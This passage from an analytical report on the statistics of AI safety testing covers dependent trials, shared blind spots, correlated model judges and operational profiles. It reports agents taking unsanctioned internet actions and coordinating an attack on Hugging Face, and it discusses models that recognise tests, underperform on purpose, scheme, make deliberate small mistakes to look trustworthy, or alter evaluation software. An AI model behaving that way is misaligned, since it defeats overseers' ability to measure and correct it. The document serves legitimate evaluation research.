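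If each flagged prompt produced one harmful response, the total was 4 out of 1,640, or 0.24%. If all five responses to each were harmful, it was 20, or 1.2%. Anthropic's figures are compatible with any total in this range. According to the card, about half of the sampled responses to one flagged prompt were affected. Kaur reads this as a description of intra-cluster correlation, in which a response to that prompt was far more likely to be harmful than a response to a typical prompt.

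Anthropic could have settled the matter by publishing the number of harmful responses and either ρ or the effective sample size. Such omissions seem to be common. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from frontier developers, Kaur found only one result that gave both an exact count of harms and an exact number of trials. None of the documents described the dependence between trials.

### How concentrated failures are in practice

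In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) gave about 225 safety-related prompts to four models and first sampled three responses to each prompt from each model, as a typical benchmark might. He set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero. None of the three responses failed for 81.7% of the prompt-model pairs, while several prompts produced failures all three times. He counted incoherent answers and failures to refuse, as well as harmful responses.

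The average failure rate was 14.4%. If every response had failed independently at that rate, only 63% of pairs would have had three clean responses. Part of the gap comes from differences between the models, since three failed about 7% to 11% of the time and the fourth failed 31.9% of the time. But the gap also appears within the fourth model. If its failures were independent, 32% of its prompts would have had three clean responses, compared with 68% if each prompt either always failed or never did. Broadwater found roughly two-thirds, so the second and third responses added very little information about that model's average failure rate.

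Broadwater then sampled each prompt 100 times at the same temperature. Many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally, and for most prompts the estimated failure rate settled only after 20 to 50 responses. Repeated sampling therefore helps answer a different question, which is whether a model that refused a particular request would eventually comply if somebody kept asking.

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to choose between testing more prompts and sampling more responses per prompt. Under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1, 100 responses to each of 100 prompts are equivalent to about 2,300 independent trials and give a likelihood ratio of 1.25. One response to each of 10,000 unrelated prompts counts as 10,000 independent trials and gives a ratio of 2.69. More prompts are therefore better than more responses per prompt for confirming a low average harm rate.

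### A chain of dependent trials

An evaluator may suspect that trials are dependent without being able to say how strongly. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, build this doubt into the calculation. They start from a model that Klotz published in 1973, in which each trial can depend on the one before it. The model has two parameters:

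- *x*, the frequency parameter, is the probability that any given trial produces a harm.
- λ, the dependence parameter, is the probability that a harm on one trial is followed by a harm on the next.

These two numbers fix the chance that a harm follows a clean trial. Call it *q*. For the harm rate to stay at *x* from one trial to the next, *x* has to equal *x*λ + (1 − *x*)*q*, so *q* is (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*). A clean result needs a clean first trial and then *n* − 1 clean trials that each follow a clean one:

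P(*n* clean) = (1 − *x*) × [1 − (1 − λ)*x*/(1 − *x*)]ⁿ⁻¹

If λ equals *x*, a harm doesn't change the chance of harm in the next trial, and the formula reduces to the one for independent trials, (1 − *x*)ⁿ. If λ is greater than *x*, harms come in bursts with an average length of 1/(1 − λ). The unsafe model's chance of passing 10,000 trials rises from 37% under independence to 61% with λ at 0.5 and 90% with λ at 0.9. At 0.9, the average burst is ten harms long, and the chance of passing is about the same as for families of ten trials that all have the same outcome.

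At the extreme, λ is 1 and the first trial determines all the others. The unsafe model then passes with probability 0.9999 however many trials the evaluator runs. Trials after the first are therefore useless, and the rule of three gives no valid bound.

The chain links each trial only to its neighbour. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that it can't represent correlations that recur at longer intervals, or changes caused by software updates. The chain therefore suits an agent's successive steps better than a benchmark with shuffled prompts, where prompts from the same family may be hundreds of trials apart.

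### The theorem

Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who has a complete prior for the harm rate and wants to know how confident to be, after *n* clean trials, that the rate is at most some bound *b*. The assessor assigns probability φ₁ to negative dependence between trials (λ below *x*, so that harms tend not to follow one another), φ₂ to positive dependence (λ above *x*), and the rest to independence. The assessor doesn't specify how strong any dependence would be or which harm rates it would go with.

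Many joint priors over *x* and λ fit these beliefs, and the theorem identifies the one that gives the lowest confidence in the bound. It applies if the assessor's prior confidence in the bound is at least φ₁ and at most 1 − φ₂. The worst prior puts the doubts where they do the most damage:

- The probability of positive dependence goes to a range of harm rates above *b*, with λ at 1. Bad models in that range pass with probability 1 − *x* instead of (1 − *x*)ⁿ.
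- The probability of negative dependence goes to a range of harm rates below *b*, with λ at 0. Good models in that range pass with probability (1 − 2*x*)ⁿ⁻¹/(1 − *x*)ⁿ⁻², which is slightly lower than (1 − *x*)ⁿ.
- All other harm rates keep independent trials.

The assessor multiplies the prior for each harm rate by the chance of passing at that rate, then adds up the products separately for rates up to *b* and rates above *b*. If *Q* is the sum for rates above *b* divided by the sum for rates up to *b*, the lowest possible confidence that the harm rate is at most *b* is 1/(1 + *Q*). When φ₁ and φ₂ are both zero, this is ordinary Bayesian inference.

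Salako and Zhao tried three priors, each with an average failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The assessors began 60%, 63% and 83% confident that the rate was at most 1 in 10,000, and each gave 5% probability to negative dependence and 5% to positive dependence. At first, the worst-case confidence stayed close to that of an assessor who assumed independence. As clean tests accumulated, the assessor who assumed independence approached certainty, while the worst-case confidence rose more slowly, peaked and then fell towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that it eventually falls this way for any φ₂ above zero.

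### Why more clean tests can lower the worst-case confidence

In their second paper, Salako and Zhao extend the method to an assessor with much weaker beliefs, like the one in the running example who could say only "I am 90% sure that the harm rate is at most 1 in 1,000,000". Suppose this assessor also gives 5% to positive dependence. The worst prior then has three parts that matter. It puts 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 1,000,000 with independent trials, 5% just above 1 in 10,000 with independent trials, and 5% just above 1 in 10,000 with perfect clustering. After *n* clean trials, the guaranteed confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 is

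0.9 × 0.999999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.999999ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.9999)

The table compares this with the guarantee for an assessor who is sure that the trials are independent.

| Clean trials | Guaranteed confidence, independence certain | Guaranteed confidence, 5% belief in positive dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 96% | 93% |
| 46,000 | 99.9% | 94.5% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 87% |
| 3,000,000 | over 99.99% | 47% |
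| 10,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.1% |

The early trials raise confidence because they eliminate the unsafe model with independent trials. By about 46,000 trials, very little of that 5% is left, and the main alternative left is the perfectly clustered model, which no amount of testing can eliminate. The acceptable model does harm once in 1,000,000 uses. Over 10 million independent trials it should produce about ten harms, and it produces none only once in about 22,000 attempts, while the clustered model produces none 9,999 times in 10,000. A clean result that long is therefore much better explained by clustering, even though the assessor began with odds of 18 to 1 against it.

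The last row is a worst case that an assessor shouldn't expect. It assumes the strongest possible clustering for unsafe models and none for acceptable ones, and it places every acceptable model at the highest rate the assessor's statement allows. If the assessor instead spread the 90% evenly over rates from zero to 1 in 1,000,000 and left the other two parts of the prior unchanged, confidence after 10 million clean trials would be 64%. The last row shows only that the assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out the collapse.

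For an evaluation of ordinary size, the height of the peak matters more than the eventual fall. At 10,000 trials, the doubt about independence lowers the guaranteed confidence by three percentage points. But if the developer requires a guaranteed confidence of 95%, this assessor can't reach it with any number of clean trials. Lowering the assessor's belief in positive dependence from 5% to 1% raises the peak to about 99%, so a good argument that the trials are independent can raise confidence more than another million trials would.

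Such an argument has to address the specific reasons for suspicion. Salako and Zhao mention that test cases may be unrepresentatively easy, or that the program judging the outputs may miss failures. Either fault could make a long run of clean trials worthless and could affect several evaluations at once. An evaluator can check for both by running the same prompts and grader on a positive control.

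### Which doubts matter

Believing that the tests are negatively dependent barely changes the result. Dependence in the chain is most negative when λ is 0, which means one harm never directly follows another. Rare, independent harms almost never occur back to back anyway. For a model that does harm once in 1,000,000 uses, setting λ to 0 raises the chance of harm after a clean trial from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 999,999.

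Some belief that the system has no faults at all softens the result considerably, because a faultless system passes every test and a long clean run no longer counts against it. If the assessor gives probability θ to a harm rate of exactly zero, the guaranteed confidence rises towards a limit as clean trials accumulate:

θ / [θ + (1 − *b*)φ₂]

With θ at 90%, φ₂ at 5% and *b* at 1 in 10,000, the limit is 94.7%. The assessor's confidence no longer falls, but it never reaches certainty, because the assessor can't use clean trials to tell a faultless system from a perfectly clustered one. Salako and Zhao apply this to a simple reactor protection system, but not to autonomous vehicles, whose software relies on machine learning. A rate of exactly zero is hard to defend for a language model, and assuming a very low rate instead only delays the fall in confidence. At a rate of one in a billion, the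 assessor's confidence would still be about 94% after 100 million clean trials.

In the second paper's autonomous-vehicle example, worst-case confidence can eventually approach certainty if some failures occur during testing, but can fall towards zero if none do. A harm followed by a clean trial rules out perfect clustering, under which the harms would never have stopped. After isolated failures, confidence recovers this way only if the assessor believed in positive dependence no more strongly than in the low target rate. Each additional failure also greatly increases the number of clean trials needed, and consecutive failures increase it further. Developers shouldn't welcome harms for this reason, but a few isolated harms in a test record do show that the tests can detect them.

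### Clustered harms in use

Dependence between uses doesn't change the expected number of harms, because averages add up whether or not the events are related. The unsafe model still averages 100 harms a day, however they are grouped. Broadwater presents the corresponding formula, the number of queries times the failure rate, as assuming independent responses, but it requires only that the average failure rate be the same in use as in the tests.

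Dependence between uses changes how the harms are spread over time. With independent uses, about 95% of days have between 80 and 120 harms. If the harms come in bursts of 1,000, there is one burst every ten days on average, and about 90% of days have no harm at all. The design effect also measures this change, since it multiplies the variance of the daily count. If uses come in groups of 1,000 that either all cause harm or all cause none, the design effect is 1,000, and the standard deviation rises from 10 harms a day to about 316.

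Bursts also make early experience with a released model less informative. If the unsafe model's harms were independent, a developer who saw no harm in the first week could almost rule that model out. With bursts of 1,000, the unsafe model causes no harm in its first week half the time.

In two incidents in the summer of 2026, harmful actions occurred together. In one, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave AI agents a cybersecurity challenge. AISI (2026) reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet against real people or organisations, all within 10 of the 122 runs. If the 19 actions had been spread at random across the runs, about 18 runs would have contained at least one.

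Some of this concentration may reflect differences between models rather than between runs of the same model. AISI, as quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), attributes 17 of the 19 actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5. All 122 runs also used the same challenge, so they are closer to many responses to one prompt than to 122 different tests, and they give a poor estimate of how often the same models would misbehave on other tasks.

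The other incident was larger. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes how OpenAI agents used an unauthorised shared message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in a post of the same title that about 1,200 agents were involved in the period under review, each in a separate sandbox (an isolated computing environment). About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's summary of METR's findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

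The evidence for dependence is the message board, through which one agent's behaviour could influence hundreds of others. The total of 700 isn't enough to prove dependence, since 1,200 independent agents, each with a 58% chance of attacking, would produce about the same total. If none of the 1,200 agents had attacked, an evaluator who assumed the separate sandboxes kept the agents independent would have counted 1,200 clean trials. Because the agents were in contact, those trials might have provided little more evidence than a single trial.

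## Do several passed evaluations count for more than one?

Developers normally run many evaluations before releasing a model. If the model passes ten, the combined evidence may be barely stronger than a single pass or hundreds of times stronger, depending on whether an unsafe model could have passed all ten for the same reason.

### When likelihood ratios multiply

Suppose two teams each run the 10,000 trials of the running example, and neither sees a harm. If the evaluations are independent given whether the model is acceptable or unsafe, the probability of both results under each hypothesis is the product of their separate probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Immediate Consequences of the Independent Evidence Conditions* shows this for any number of results. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply too. Two passes give a ratio of 2.69 × 2.69, or 7.24, which raises an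 evaluator's probability that the model is acceptable from 50% to 88%.

Most other confirmation measures treat these two passes differently, although the evaluations are equally good:

| Measure | First pass | Second pass |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Ratio | 1.46 | 1.20 |
| Z | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Likelihood ratio | 2.69 | 2.69 |

*A Bayesian Account of Independent Evidence with Applications* (Fitelson 2001) uses the idea of independent evidence to choose between measures. Fitelson showed that a large class of them meets some basic requirements suggested by the philosopher C. S. Peirce, then argued that further natural constraints rule out all but a very small class. Hawthorne and Fitelson later cited this work as one of the strong grounds for preferring the likelihood ratio.

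The likelihood ratios may not multiply even when two teams share no methods, because "unsafe" covers many harm rates. Suppose half of unsafe models do harm once in 1,000 uses and the other half once in 100,000. One clean evaluation of 10,000 trials then has a likelihood ratio of 2.19. Two together have a ratio of 2.39, whereas multiplying would give 4.79. The first evaluation almost rules out the models that do harm often, and the second does little to rule out the rest.

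### The limit set by a shared blind spot

If an acceptable model always passes and an unsafe model passes each evaluation with probability 0.5, each independent pass doubles the odds that the model is acceptable. Ten such passes multiply the odds by 1,024.

Now suppose that 10% of unsafe models have a shared blind spot, a single cause that lets them pass every test in the set. The other 90% still pass each evaluation with probability 0.5, independently. The chance that an unsafe model passes all ten is:

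0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ = 0.1009

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.1009, or 9.9. In general, if the shared cause is present in an unsafe model with probability *c*, and an unsafe model without it passes each of *k* evaluations with probability *q*, the ratio is:

1 / [*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*ᵏ] < 1/*c*

As *k* grows, the second term in the brackets shrinks to zero and the ratio approaches 1/*c*. The ratio is lower if acceptable models sometimes fail, so it never exceeds 1/*c*.

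| Evaluations passed | No shared cause | 1% chance of a shared cause | 10% chance of a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.98 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 8 | 7.5 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 24 | 7.8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 20 | about 1 million | just under 100 | just under 10 |

An evaluator who starts at even odds and ignores the 10% chance that the evaluations share a blind spot will conclude after ten passes that the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsafe, when the correct figure is about 1 in 11. Passing ten more evaluations with the same blind spot barely changes that figure. But if the ten new evaluations have a separate 10% chance of sharing a different blind spot, independent of the first, passing them lowers the chance to about 1 in 99.

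### What could let an unsafe model pass everything?

Programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. Engineers once hoped to make software more reliable by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs, which works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, and the researchers ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

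Graders can cause a similar problem. Evaluators often use a language model, called a judge, to decide whether an output is harmful. If the same judge scores every suite and misses some kind of harm, a model that causes that kind of harm can pass them all. Using a panel of judges from different companies doesn't fully solve this, because their errors also coincide.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. More accurate models shared more errors, even after the researchers accounted for which company had made them. When the researchers used one model's answers to mark the others, models less accurate than this judge got inflated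 scores, because the wrong answers they shared with it were marked correct. A model judging safety might likewise overlook harmful responses of a kind it would produce itself, though this study didn't test that.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied judges that choose the better of two responses. Their main panel had ten judges, made by pairing each of five small open-weight models with two prompt formats. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. By the design-effect formula used for families of prompts, the panel carried about as much information as 3.5 independent judges.

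The frontier judges were more accurate, but their errors were more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right an average of 92% of the time on a general set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. These figures imply that when one judge is wrong about a comparison, the chance that another is also wrong rises from about 8% to about 60%. On a safety-related set, the correlation was 0.60, and the majority vote was right 68% of the time, no better than the judges' individual average of 71%.

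When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for the difficulty of each comparison, as measured by the open-weight judges, the correlation among frontier judges hardly changed on the general set, so difficulty probably explains little of this pattern there. Mistakes in the reference answers are another possible explanation. Random label errors made little difference to the main panel's correlation, but they could matter more for judges that are right 92% of the time, since a mistaken label makes every correct judge appear wrong together.

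Mixing strong and weak judges made their errors more independent. The errors of a frontier judge and an open-weight judge had an average correlation of 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But mixing didn't guarantee better decisions. On the general set, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges from different companies.

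Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with "decision models", a cheaper, faster kind of automated judge. It reports that the language models, even when set to high effort, repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The results don't show whether the cause was training, overly literal reading, unstated scoring conventions or disagreement among the human raters.

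Test items in the training data are another possible common cause. A model trained on the prompts of the public suites may learn to refuse those prompts without becoming safer on others, and would then pass every public suite. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found possible signs of such leakage in forecasting. The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, and a pattern at the extremes was consistent with the models having seen some answers in training. The correlations alone are weaker evidence of shared faults than they look, because a surprising event makes any two sensible forecasters wrong in the same direction.

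Evaluations can also all omit the same context. If each of the ten suites tests a model within a single session, none can expose a harm that appears only after the model has built up memory over many sessions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) found this gap in tests that Google DeepMind had used to argue that one of its models could not cause severe harm.

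A model that recognises tests could pass suites that have nothing in common except being recognisable as tests. Kaur considers a model that adopts a single strategy whenever it infers that it is in a test. Its safety then affects the results only through that strategy, so all the evaluations together can provide no more evidence about its safety than knowing the strategy would. If all acceptable models and 10% of unsafe ones adopt the strategy of behaving well in tests, even knowing that a model had adopted it would multiply the odds that the model is acceptable by only 10, the same ceiling of 1/*c*.

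### When a spotless record counts against a model

Acceptable models make minor mistakes, and a model that behaves well only in tests may make none during them. Suppose an acceptable model has an 80% chance of completing each evaluation without a minor violation. Its chance of completing ten independent evaluations without one is only 11%. Suppose also that 20% of unsafe models recognise every test and never commit a violation in one, while the others have a 50% chance of completing each evaluation without a violation. An unsafe model then has about a 20% chance of completing all ten without a violation.

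The likelihood ratio is 0.107/0.201, or 0.53, so an evaluator who started at even odds should now be only 35% confident that the model is acceptable. A violation in exactly one of the ten evaluations would instead have favoured the model being acceptable by a factor of 34, because an acceptable model produces that record 27% of the time and an unsafe model 0.8% of the time. The single violation would rule out the unsafe models that never commit violations in tests, and the nine clean results would make the other unsafe models unlikely.

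Navaie writes that an apparent pass may be evidence of deception. This is true only if an unsafe model is more likely than an acceptable one to pass every evaluation. For rare harms, that takes a great deal of testing. In the running example, if 10% of unsafe models recognise every test, the likelihood ratio rises to just over 9 after about 68,000 clean trials and then slowly declines. It falls below 1 only after 2.3 million, by which point an acceptable model would probably have done harm at least once. For minor faults that acceptable models often show, ten evaluations can be enough.

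The argument works only for faults that are tolerable in an acceptable model. It also assumes that the deceptive model tries to be perfect. A model that knew evaluators distrusted perfect records could make an occasional minor mistake on purpose, so such mistakes would no longer count strongly in its favour.

### Does varied evidence always confirm more?

In philosophy, the variety-of-evidence thesis is the claim that more varied evidence gives stronger confirmation, other things being equal. Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann challenged it with a model that Claveau (2013) sets out and revises in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*. Bovens and Hartmann define variety in terms of reliability, so two sources are independent if the reliability of one has no bearing on the reliability of the other.

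In the fully independent case, only the truth of the hypothesis connects the two reports. Claveau identifies this as the "conjunctive fork" of Elliott Sober's 1989 paper on independent evidence about a common cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle*, a common cause of this kind makes each report more probable, and the two reports are independent once we know whether the cause is present. Not every common cause meets these conditions, according to the same entry. The model's safety doesn't meet them if two evaluations also share a faulty grader, because one pass still makes the other more probable after we know that the model is unsafe.

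In Bovens and Hartmann's model, each source is reliable with probability *r*. A reliable source always reports the truth, so a reliable evaluation passes a model only if it is acceptable. An unreliable source gives a positive report with probability *α*, whatever the truth. After two passes, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety is:

- Independent reliability: [(*r* + *α*(1 − *r*)) / (*α*(1 − *r*))]²
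- Shared reliability: (*r* + *α*²(1 − *r*)) / (*α*²(1 − *r*))

Two positive reports sometimes provide more support when the sources share their reliability than when they are independent, namely when (1 − *α*)(1 − *r*) is greater than 0.5. Sources with shared reliability are either both truthful or both guessing. If guesses are rarely positive, two positive reports suggest that the sources aren't guessing. When the evaluator had little trust in them at first, this gain in trust can add more support than a report from an independent source would.

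Claveau replies that unreliable sources in science rarely give a new random answer each time. Computing a misleading correlation twice from the same data gives the same misleading result. He also discusses the OPERA experiment, which appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light because of an equipment fault. Running it again with an identical setup would have produced the same error.

He therefore replaces the guessing source with a biased one, which either always reports positive or always reports negative. If two such sources share both their reliability and their bias, the second report adds nothing. The ratio stays at its value for a single report, (*r* + *α*(1 − *r*)) / (*α*(1 − *r*)), where *α* is the probability that an unreliable source is biased towards a positive report. The table compares the three cases.

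| *r* | *α* | Independent reliability | Shared, guessing | Shared, biased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 3.4 | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 90% | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

With biased sources, fully independent sources always confirm more than fully dependent ones. But Claveau finds that the thesis can fail again when sources are partly independent. If the evaluator thinks it extremely unlikely that either source is reliable, and an unreliable one would probably report negatively, slightly dependent sources can confirm more than fully independent ones. These exceptions never occur when the evaluator's trust in each source is above 18%, and they cover about 2% of the possible combinations of trust, bias and degree of independence. Claveau cautions against reading that 2% as a probability.

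A faulty safety evaluation is usually better described as a biased source. A judge that can't recognise a type of harm will miss it again on a second run, and a text-only suite will never expose a fault with images. These faults also make a pass more likely, so *α* is close to 1. Bovens and Hartmann's exception requires *α* below one half, so it can't arise here even in their own model.

None of the exceptions remain in the limiting case where a faulty evaluation always passes the model. An acceptable model is then certain to pass both evaluations, and an unsafe one passes both only if both are faulty, so the likelihood ratio is one divided by the probability that both are faulty. Anything that lowers that probability strengthens the evidence, at every degree of independence.

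The guessing source fits one kind of fault, in which a judge's verdicts vary at random when it scores the same output again. Rerunning the judge would expose this fault through inconsistent verdicts. Consistent verdicts rule out only this kind of unreliability, since a biased judge can also be consistent.

### The review of DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind published one for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind held that scheming on that scale would require the model to have both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation. The model had failed at tasks requiring these abilities, and those failures counted as a "pass" for safety.

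The case cited eleven evaluations of situational awareness. Nine of them tested essentially the same thing, whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to complete its task, so Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests. If each distinct test had a likelihood ratio of 2, passing eleven would multiply the odds by 2,048, while passing three would multiply them by 8. A 10% chance that a capable model deliberately underperformed on all three would reduce the factor of 8 to 4.7. DeepMind acknowledged this possibility, but the reviewers found no measures to rule it out.

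They had similar doubts about the five stealth evaluations and thought only two gave meaningful support. In one, the model had to cover up its traces, and in the other it had to get prohibited content past an active monitor. Failure at a third, a long strategic task, could equally have come from poor planning. Overall, they judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model lacked the behaviours the tests measured, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use.

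Their broader objection was that DeepMind relied almost entirely on one type of evidence, behavioural testing, without arguing that this was enough. Safety engineers in other industries combine tests with formal analysis, operating experience, arguments based on the design, checks on the development process and independent assessment. The blind-spot formula supports the objection, because if a model can underperform on all behavioural tests, adding more of them does not raise the ceiling of 1/*c*, while evidence from the model's internal workings or its development could.

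Barrett and colleagues reasoned in terms of likelihood ratios but did not calculate a numerical score, because they thought the probabilities were too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it closely, but that the results were not directly useful. The team also had little contact with DeepMind and could not tell whether the company had used the case to decide on deployment.

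Adding another type of evidence helps only if the cause that corrupts the existing evidence can't also corrupt the new evidence. The reviewers point out that a model deployed inside the company might be able to alter the evaluation software. A model with that access could affect both tests of its behaviour and measurements of its internal workings, and the two would then miss the same problems despite their different methods.

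## How often will the harm occur in deployment?

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that an unsafe model does harm as often in deployment as in the tests. This is true if the tests contain the same situations in the same proportions as deployment, and if the model behaves the same way in both. Evidence from 2026 suggests that common safety tests meet neither condition.

### The operational profile

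Suppose we sort conversations into kinds, such as coding help, medical questions and requests for weapons. If kind *i* makes up a share *wᵢ* of use, and the model does harm in a fraction *pᵢ* of conversations of that kind, the harm rate in use is:

*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …

An operational profile lists the kinds of use and the share each makes up. It also covers circumstances, such as which tools the model has. A test set has its own shares, and finding no harm in the tests limits the harm rate only for that mix. Kaur shows that it places no limit on the rate in deployment unless some assumption links the two sets of shares. All the harm could occur in a kind of use that is almost absent from the tests but makes up almost all of deployment.

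A rare kind of conversation can cause the same problem. Suppose the unsafe model in the running example does harm in every conversation of one kind and in no others, and that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 uses. The model's harm rate is still 1 in 10,000. But if none of the 10,000 test prompts is of that kind, the model is certain to pass, and the likelihood ratio falls from 2.69 to at most 1.

Tests can limit the harm rate in deployment even if they only roughly match real use. If no kind of input is more than ten times as common in deployment as in the tests, then each kind adds at most ten times as much to the harm rate, and the total is at most ten times as high. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean trials put the harm rate in the tests below about 1 in 3,300, so the rate in deployment is below about 1 in 330. However, the evaluator has to defend the factor of ten, and no factor is large enough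 to account for a kind of input that the tests leave out.

### Testing one dangerous kind on purpose

It can also help to test some kinds of use more often than they occur in deployment. Suppose a model does harm in 1% of conversations of one kind, that kind makes up 1 in 10,000 of all uses, and the model never does harm elsewhere. Its overall harm rate is 1 in 1,000,000, or about one harm a day at a million uses a day. Ten thousand representative tests would include about one conversation of the dangerous kind and produce 0.01 harms on average, so there would be a 99% chance of seeing no harm. Five hundred tests of only the dangerous kind would produce five harms on average, and the chance of seeing none would be 0.99^500, or 0.7%.

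If those 500 tests found no harm, they would also set a much lower limit on the overall harm rate. By the rule of three, the harm rate within that kind of use would be below 0.6%. Multiplying this by that kind's share of all use gives an overall rate below about 1 in 1.7 million. Representative testing would need about 5 million trials without harm, 10,000 times as many, to reach the same limit.

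To get this gain, the evaluator must identify the dangerous kind of request before testing and know how common it is. If it makes up 1 in 1,000 uses instead of 1 in 10,000, the limit rises to about 1 in 170,000. The share can also change after release, because people who discover that such requests work may make them more often and tell others.

Finally, relying on targeted tests alone assumes that no other kind of input is dangerous. Suppose a second kind, equally rare, leads to harm half the time. It would cause about 50 harms a day, and the 500 targeted tests could never reveal it because they cover only the first kind. Ten thousand representative tests would have a 39% chance of revealing it. An evaluator who isn't sure they have listed every dangerous kind therefore has a reason to run both targeted and representative tests.

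Yu and colleagues reinterpret benchmark scores using an operational profile, which describes how common each kind of request is in real use. For each category of harm, they multiply that frequency by the fraction of benchmark prompts that a model fails to refuse. Models refused sexual requests about as often as violent or extremist ones, but the estimated frequency of sexual content in use was about ten times higher because users ask for it more. This calculation assumes that models refuse real requests in a category as often as benchmark requests, which may not be true if the benchmark requests are unusually blunt.

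### Benchmark prompts and ordinary use

Kaur compared prompts from two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of conversations with language models. One measure compared the words in the prompts, and another used a neural network to compare their meaning. Benchmark prompts had a word similarity of 0.18 to one another but only about 0.057 to the real queries. The corresponding similarities in meaning were 0.19 and about 0.055.

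She also found that the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries. She concludes that together they sample a narrow and partly redundant set of adversarial prompts, and still don't represent deployment.

Kaur acknowledges that the comparison covers only ordinary use. Deployment also includes deliberate attacks, and benchmarks of harmful requests could resemble those attacks, as their designers intend, even if they are far from everyday conversation. She knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle this, and thinks building one matters more than enlarging the existing benchmarks. Similarity scores also don't show whether a benchmark overstates or understates the harm rate. Prompts that all ask for something dangerous might well produce harm more often than ordinary conversations do.

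### Replaying old conversations with a new model

A developer can avoid guessing the operational profile by sampling from past use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI researchers published in June 2026, tests this approach on ChatGPT conversations. It has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the previous model. Keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
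2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Have another model grade the responses for each known kind, and use the resulting rates as forecasts.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. They included only users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models, and left out business accounts, customers who reach the models through their own software, and conversations with attached files. The operational profile therefore covers only part of ChatGPT's use, and the forecasts may not hold elsewhere.

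The main test was to forecast GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour in 20 categories. The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### How close the forecasts came

The forecast and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across three releases, two of which the researchers analysed in retrospect. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The table gives rates for five of the GPT-5.4 categories, in cases per 100,000 responses, alongside those for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

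| Category | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.4 | Observed for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with violent crime | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25.0 |
| Lying about tools | 198.2 | 206.8 | 65.0 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 322.3 | 267.7 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 35.2 | 11.0 |

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. If a developer had set a limit of 1 in 10,000, the unsafe rate in the running example, the forecast would have been well below the limit, but the real rate would have been more than three times the limit. Forecasts were too low in 12 of the 20 categories and too high in seven.

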